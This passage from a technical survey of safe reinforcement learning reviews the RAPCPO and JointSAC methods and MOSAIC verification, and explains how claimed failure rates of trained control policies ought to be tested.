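P-safety alone does not make an agent finish its task. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead require a minimum probability of reaching the goal without an accident, and minimise cost under that constraint.

Their algorithm, RAPCPO, learns a value V that is −1 at the goal and 1 in the unsafe set. With their scaling constant set to 1, the value in a living state satisfies

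V(x) = min{ g(x), γ E[V(X₁) | X₀ = x] },

where g is a positive function chosen by the designer, such as one based on the distance to the goal. Pan and colleagues prove that whenever V(x) is negative, the agent reaches the goal safely with probability at least −V(x).

This bound can be loose because it subtracts the probability of an accident from the probability of success. Under the random policy in the five-state example, state 3 has a success probability of 0.6 but a certificate of only γ(0.6 − 0.4), or about 0.2. Discounting also lowers the certificate. With γ = 0.999, it is only 0.37 for an agent that is certain to reach the goal after 1,000 steps.

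RAPCPO corrects for discounting by dividing −V by φ, the average of γᵀ over successful runs, where T is the number of steps to the goal. Pan and colleagues do not consider the result a certified bound. With exact values, it would be a lower bound on the success probability, because successful runs contribute at most φ times that probability to −V. But neural networks estimate both V and φ, and if the estimate of φ is too low, the result can exceed the true probability.

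In states where this estimate meets the required probability, the agent reduces cost while also trying to improve its chance of success. In other states, it tries only to improve that chance. For finite MDPs, Pan and colleagues sketch a proof that the policy converges to a local optimum of this substitute problem, provided that the step sizes are suitable and some policy meets the constraint with a margin. The result does not show that the trained network meets the original probability limit.

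In the experiments, the required success probability was 0.5. With the same number of training iterations, RAPCPO was more successful than RC-PPO, an earlier method for deterministic systems:

| Simulated task | RAPCPO: safe arrivals | RC-PPO: safe arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 78.5% | 62.3% |
| FixedWing | 88.7% | 74.0% |

Two other tasks added random noise to the actions. RAPCPO succeeded in 94 per cent of runs with a one-legged hopper and 80 per cent with a running robot. A version without g succeeded in only 32 and 44 per cent, because it received no signal until it happened to reach the goal.

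These rates are well above 0.5, consistent with a cautious estimate. In the hopper task, required probabilities from 0.1 to 0.7 all produced high success rates at moderate cost, but cost rose sharply at 0.8 and above. The required probability therefore works more like a tuning parameter than a prediction of the agent's success rate.

### Switching between reward and safety

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, aim for no accidents at all, even when an adversary disturbs the system. Their method uses a safety margin g(x), which is negative in unsafe states. From it, the agent learns a safety value Y, roughly the smallest margin it can expect if it continues with its current policy. It also learns a joint value

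Q = (1 − γ) min{r, g} + γ min{ r + E[next Q], Y }.

Because of the second minimum, earning more reward raises Q only where the expected reward is smaller than Y. Where Y is smaller, the agent has to choose a safer action to raise Q. Rewards and margins have different units, so the designer multiplies the margin by a factor K. If K is too small, the agent gives up reward even where there is little danger.

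For finite sets of states, actions and disturbances, Rao and colleagues prove that learning converges to a policy that never leaves the region where safety is achievable and earns as much as any such policy can. The proof needs Y to adapt faster than Q and the learned values to be close to a safe configuration already. It also needs K to be at least

(2 − γ)R / ((1 − γ)m),

where R is the largest reward and m is the smallest safety value, before scaling, of any policy in the safe configuration. For γ = 0.99, R = 1 and m = 0.1, K must be at least 1,010.

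A further assumption is that every action that might lead out of the safe region has a negative safety value. This is hard to meet when accidents happen by chance, because Y averages over next states. An action that leads to a margin of 1 with probability 0.9 and to an accident with margin −1 with probability 0.1 has an average of 0.8, so the agent would count it as safe. The designer could make the margin in unsafe states much more negative, but the smaller the risk, the more negative it must be.

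The neural-network version, JointSAC, has no such guarantee. Rao and colleagues trained it five times on each of 11 simulated tasks and tested each policy in 300 runs with adversarial disturbances. The average safety cost per run was at most 0.03, and it rounded to 0.00 in seven tasks. If a violation adds at least 1 to the safety cost, an average that rounds to 0.00 could include up to seven unsafe runs among a task's 1,500. On the hopper task with the average of 0.03, JointSAC earned a reward of 3,267, compared with 1,170 for a safety filter that had no violations.

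### Checking a trained network afterwards

A designer can also verify a trained network, however it was trained. Bacci and Parker's *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced MOSAIC, which computes upper bounds on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. It requires a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, a finite set of actions and a known deterministic model of the environment. Randomness comes from faults in executing the actions, such as an action failing to execute or executing twice.

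MOSAIC turns the infinite set of states into a finite MDP:

1. It groups states into boxes, each given by a range for every variable.
2. It splits each box into parts where the network always chooses the same action. To find them, it calculates the range of outputs the network can produce for a range of inputs, and divides the box further where the choice is unclear.
3. For each part and each possible fault, it calculates a box that contains every possible next state.
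4. It treats the parts of a box as choices in an MDP and uses a probabilistic model checker to find the highest failure probability.

A box counts as a failure if it contains any failure state, and the model checker computes the probability of failure as if the agent were always in the worst part of its box. Bacci and Parker prove that the result is an upper bound on the true probability from every starting state in the box.

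Suppose a cart fails at position 10 or beyond, and the network moves it forward by 1 from any position between 7.5 and 8.5. With probability 0.1 the action executes twice, taking the cart to between 9.5 and 10.5. Some of these positions are failures, so the one-step bound for the whole box is 0.1. Splitting the box at 8 gives a bound of 0 for positions below 8 and 0.1 for the rest. MOSAIC splits boxes this way to tighten its bounds and identify which starting regions meet a given limit.

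Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two small control problems, a cart balancing a pole and a pendulum. The method is much harder to apply to a humanoid, because with 30 state variables, halving the range of each one once produces about a billion boxes. MOSAIC's bound, like other model-based bounds, holds only if the environment model is right.

### How to test a claimed failure rate

For most large networks, the evidence for safety is a measured failure rate. The sample-size rules for counting accidents apply to one fixed policy, but papers usually report averages over several training runs with different random seeds. The experiments in this section vary in how much they report:

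| Source | Training seeds | Test runs per seed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, lunar lander | 10 | 200 | simulation |
| Mestres and colleagues | 5 | training curves only | simulation, plus uncounted hardware trials |
| Pan and colleagues | not stated | not stated | simulation, with action noise in two tasks |
| Rao and colleagues | 5 | 300 | simulation with an adversary |

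An average over seeds can hide a policy that always fails. The safety of the cumulative-cost method that Chen and colleagues tested on CarGoal1 varied widely between training runs. Its mean and standard deviation would be the same if nine training runs in ten produced policies that were safe 99.3 per cent of the time and the tenth produced one that was never safe. Anyone deploying a single network should therefore test that network. For a claim about the training method, the number of seeds matters more than the number of test runs, and the five seeds used in the pSRL experiments are too few.

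The length of a test run matters just as much, because small risks add up. If the risk stays constant, a system that fails in 0.1 per cent of ten-second episodes has a 30 per cent chance of failing within an hour. A short test can also miss dangers that build up slowly, such as an overheating motor.

Finally, the test has to use the same definition of failure and the same conditions as the intended use. In simulation, Mestres and colleagues count the drone as unsafe when it comes within 0.1 metres of an obstacle, which is stricter than avoiding a collision. A simulation that varies friction and delays averages over the conditions the designer thought of, but the real robot may meet others. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the real drone meets its nominal 5 per cent limit, an engineer would need 59 representative flights in a row without a violation.
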